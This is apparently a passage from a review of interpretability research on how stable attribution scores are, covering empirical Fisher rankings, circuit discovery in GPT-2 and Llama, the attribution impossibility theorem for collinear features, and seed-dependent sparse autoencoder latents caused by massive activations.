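Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, use a matrix much like the empirical Fisher to look for circuits that do not depend on how someone words a prompt. They average the gradient of a task metric over five paraphrases of each prompt, which gives one vector $\bar g_i$ per prompt, and find the leading directions of

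$$\sum_i \bar g_i\,\bar g_i^\top$$

for the weights in each attention or MLP layer. The empirical Fisher matrix has the same form, but uses the gradient of the label's log-probability and does not average over paraphrases first. Heads that ranked highly by these directions accounted for the behaviour of GPT-2 small about as well as heads chosen by attribution patching, and on some tasks better. A simpler score, the average squared size of the same gradients, did little better than a random ranking. That score adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix and leaves out the size of the weights, so its failure is a warning about using squared gradients alone.

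This comparison tested faithfulness but did not measure how much each ranking changed between sets of paraphrases. None of these studies compares the stability of the empirical Fisher with that of another score on the same resampled prompts. In theory, the empirical Fisher should be less stable than the Fisher information when new data have similar inputs but different label frequencies, because only the empirical Fisher depends on the labels.

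### New training seeds

*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026) trained networks to recognise heat-stressed coral from 13 samples. Each sample had 90,579 measurements of genes, proteins, metabolites and microbes, and a separate encoder network processed each of these four kinds. After 20 training steps, Victor scored each measurement by the absolute gradients of its encoder's outputs with respect to that measurement, and kept the top 1,300 across all four kinds.

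Victor compared the selections using an index that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical selections. The index for the gradient selections was between 0.00 and 0.06 when networks differed only in their training seed. A t-test, which does not use a network, selected the same measurements every time. The index for the gradient selections rose to between 0.13 and 0.30 when the seed stayed the same but the training samples changed. The ranking therefore depended more on the network's random initial weights than on the data.

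The likely reason is that the encoders had barely changed from their initial state when Victor scored the measurements, because training had been short and used a low learning rate. Networks that kept random measurements classified the samples about as well as those that kept measurements selected by gradient score (0.902 against 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Earlier versions of the paper concluded from the scores that proteins mattered more than genes, but Victor has since withdrawn that conclusion.

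The study gives good reason not to interpret gradients from a barely trained network. It provides less evidence about fully trained networks, and it covers only one dataset. Its score also measures the effect on an encoder's outputs rather than on the final prediction, so a measurement could score highly even if it had no effect on the prediction.

### Score noise and real differences between networks

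A feature's scores can differ between two networks because the scores are noisy or because the networks use the feature differently. Victor's disagreements came from differences between the networks, since the scores used every training sample and no random sampling. Both causes are present in most studies.

We can separate the effect of limited data from that of differences between networks by scoring each network on two halves of the data. Suppose the scores from the two halves have a correlation of 0.9 within each network, but scores from different networks have a correlation of only 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by 0.9 gives 0.56, an estimate of the correlation between networks if we had unlimited data. Most of the disagreement would then come from differences between the networks.

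When a feature's score differs between networks, researchers can remove the feature from each one and measure the effect. If the effects differ in the same way as the scores, the networks depend on the feature to different degrees, and a faithful score should differ too. If the effects are similar, the difference comes from the scoring method. Input features are the same in every network, but neuron 12 in one network need not correspond to neuron 12 in another. Researchers must therefore match hidden features first, and poor matching can make a stable score look unstable.

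### The collinearity theorem

Some disagreement between networks is unavoidable when features are collinear, which means strongly correlated. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can then have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it puts one feature above another whenever the first has the higher score in the model.
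- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

"Faithful" here means agreeing with a model's scores, not with the effects of ablation. "Complete" is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

The theorem has one premise, which Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two features in a collinear group, training can produce one model in which the first has the higher score and another in which the second does. The proof starts with a complete ranking, which must place one of the two features higher, say the first. If the ranking is also stable, it must place the first higher for every model. But in one of the models the second feature has the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to that model. Caraker and colleagues verified the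 proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

A linear model with two inputs shows why collinearity makes the premise likely. Suppose both inputs have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, both true weights are 1, and the outcome has Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. Models with weights of 1.1 and 0.9, or 0.9 and 1.1, each have an expected loss only 0.0001 nats above the minimum. If the inputs were uncorrelated, the increase would be 100 times as large. With 1,000 training examples, the difference between the fitted weights has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so training could easily produce either model.

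| Score | Weights 1.1 and 0.9 | Weights 0.9 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information, first input | 1.21 | 0.81 |
| Fisher information, second input | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| Fisher information, one gate on both inputs | 3.98 | 3.98 |

The empirical Fisher is almost the same as the Fisher information here, because the labels nearly follow each model's predictions. The reversal is a real difference between the models, so a better estimator would not remove it. Setting the first input to zero causes a KL divergence of 0.605 nats in one model and 0.405 in the other, exactly half the Fisher information in each case.

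The proof does not use correlation, so the theorem applies whenever two models rank a pair of features in opposite orders, whatever the reason. A single model that reverses the order is enough, however rare it is. The theorem therefore does not establish how often rankings change in practice.

Caraker and colleagues looked for such changes mainly with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging over the orders in which they could be added. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their evidence is less clear on how different two features must be to avoid the problem. At a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the true coefficients, rankings reversed 48% of the time in one experiment and never in another.

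The purpose of the ranking determines which property to give up. Someone explaining a single deployed model can give up stability, because the ranking only has to describe that model. A lender who must explain why it refused a loan is in this position, although Caraker and colleagues point out that retraining could change the stated reason from low income to high debt relative to income.

Someone studying what models of a given kind tend to learn can give up completeness instead. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of independently trained models and reporting ties. On artificial data, averaging over 25 models reduced reversals within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%. Ties are essential because even if two features have exactly the same average score across all possible models, averaging over a finite number of them will still rank one above the other by chance. We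 should therefore call a pair tied unless the difference is large compared with its standard error.

Another way to give up completeness is to score correlated features as a group. In the linear example, a single gate on both inputs has a Fisher information of 3.98 in either model. This is almost twice the sum of the separate scores, because the diagonal leaves out the interaction between the two inputs.

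Giving up faithfulness is rarely attractive, because a fixed order for two interchangeable features would be wrong for half of all models. A training procedure that always produces the same model avoids the premise, but it only hides the alternatives that would have fitted the data equally well.

None of these retraining studies compares the empirical Fisher's stability with that of a first-order score. In the linear example, the choice between them doesn't affect the order, because the first input scores higher in one model and lower in the other whether or not we square the gate derivatives.

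### Estimators and substitutes

A circuit can also change when the model and the prompts stay the same. Méloux and colleagues found circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven combinations of gradient estimator, averaging rule and substitute activation, then compared each circuit with the most central of the seven. On the naming task, the central circuit had six connections. Averaging the gradient at only the original and altered prompts gave a circuit with nine connections, only one of which was in the central circuit. On the years task, changing both the averaging rule and the substitute activation gave a circuit with 10 connections, 3 of which were among the 28 in the central circuit.

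The two circuits for the years task disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so this measure barely distinguishes them. Good performance on it is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the right connections.

The scoring method can affect which components a circuit contains more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, component circuits found for the same task with integrated gradients and with relevance patching had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits found for two different tasks with integrated gradients.

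A new substitute changes the quantity we are estimating, so some of these differences are not errors. Méloux and colleagues, for example, added random noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small instead of using an altered prompt. As they raised the size of the noise from 0.01 to 5, different connections became important, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2.

The analyses agreed much more on which connections to leave out than on which to include. Méloux and colleagues obtained 330 circuits for the years task in GPT-2 small by varying several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits. The most common connection, from a late MLP layer to the logits, appeared in 91.5%.

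The Jaccard index treats all connections equally, so two circuits can look very different even if they share the few connections that matter most. The study covers only edge attribution patching and its variants, on three simple language tasks. But Méloux and colleagues expect similar problems with other methods, because any method that averages variable effects and then applies a cutoff can amplify small changes.

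### Massive activations in sparse autoencoders

For researchers who score sparse autoencoder latents, the autoencoder's training seed is one more analysis choice. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same activations from each of ten language models. They ranked the latents in each autoencoder and counted how many of the top 50 also appeared in an autoencoder trained with another seed.

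They counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of any latent in the other autoencoder, whether or not the match was in that autoencoder's top 50. The percentages below therefore measure how often each score selects latents that reappear with another seed, not whether two scores select the same latents. In each pair, the first number is for ordinary autoencoders and the second is for autoencoders trained after a correction.

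| Latents | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All latents, ordinary autoencoders | 46.6 | 62.9 | 47.8 | 66.2 | 58.1 |
| Top 50 by zero ablation | 5.5 → 73.0 | 6.0 → 92.0 | 6.0 → 99.5 | 39.5 → 94.5 | 92.0 → 94.5 |
| Top 50 by mean ablation | 4.0 → 71.5 | 2.0 → 92.0 | 6.0 → 99.5 | 39.5 → 93.0 | 95.0 → 94.5 |
| Top 50 by activation times gradient | 12.5 → 83.5 | 6.0 → 89.5 | 0.0 → 94.0 | 17.0 → 93.0 | 16.0 → 46.5 |
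| Top 50 by integrated gradients | 7.0 → 82.0 | 10.0 → 90.5 | 0.0 → 96.0 | 11.0 → 96.5 | 31.0 → 88.0 |

In the first four models, the latents that matter most are less likely to reappear than an average latent. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates, often at only a few tokens. They can put up to 99.9% of the activation variance along a single direction. An autoencoder can represent that direction with one latent, or with several that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel. The training objective does not favour either solution, so each seed can produce a different set of latents.

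Suppose the dominant signal has size 10 and is represented by two latents, each at 60 degrees to its direction and on opposite sides. Together they reproduce the signal exactly when each has an activation of 10. Removing one leaves an error of size 10, as large as the error from removing both. Most of this error lies outside the dominant direction, because the removed latent no longer cancels the remaining latent's component there. Another autoencoder might tilt its two latents along a perpendicular axis. Their cosine similarity with the first pair would then be only 0.25 in absolute value, so none would count as shared.

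The correction removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the autoencoder's output. For an autoencoder that has already been trained, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding from the ranking any latent even slightly aligned with that direction. This excluded less than 4% of active latents and raised sharing among the top 50 to at least 77.5% in every model. But it also discards latents whose removal substantially worsens the model's predictions. In GPT-2, removing one of the original top 50 raised the loss by an average of 0.097 nats, compared with 0.013 for removing one of the top 50 after the exclusion.

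In the most affected models, the scores therefore correctly identify latents that matter in one autoencoder, but those latents depend partly on its seed. Using more text to rank the latents would not help. When Delisle and Tan resampled the articles used to rank latents in GPT-2, the 95% confidence interval for zero ablation was 5.5% to 5.5%.

In Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, both kinds of ablation select latents that reappear, while the two gradient scores mostly select latents that do not. After the correction, integrated gradients nearly match ablation, but activation times gradient reaches only 46.5%. Both gradient scores sum absolute values over tokens, so curvature is a more likely cause of the remaining gap between them than cancellation. The integrated gradients for the ordinary autoencoders in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B did not fully converge, so those two figures are less certain.

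The value used to replace a latent's activation can matter as much as the choice of score. In GPT-2, replacing activations with random values from other tokens, including zeros, gave 4.0% overlap among the top 50 latents. With the same autoencoders, replacing only non-zero activations with other non-zero values gave 83.0%.

The comparison does not include the empirical Fisher. The most similar measure it includes is the absolute value of activation times gradient. The empirical Fisher gives more weight to tokens with extreme values, so it could rank the irreproducible latents even higher. The Fisher information could have the same problem, because Delisle and Tan found the same pattern in GPT-2 when they ranked latents by the KL divergence that the Fisher information approximates.
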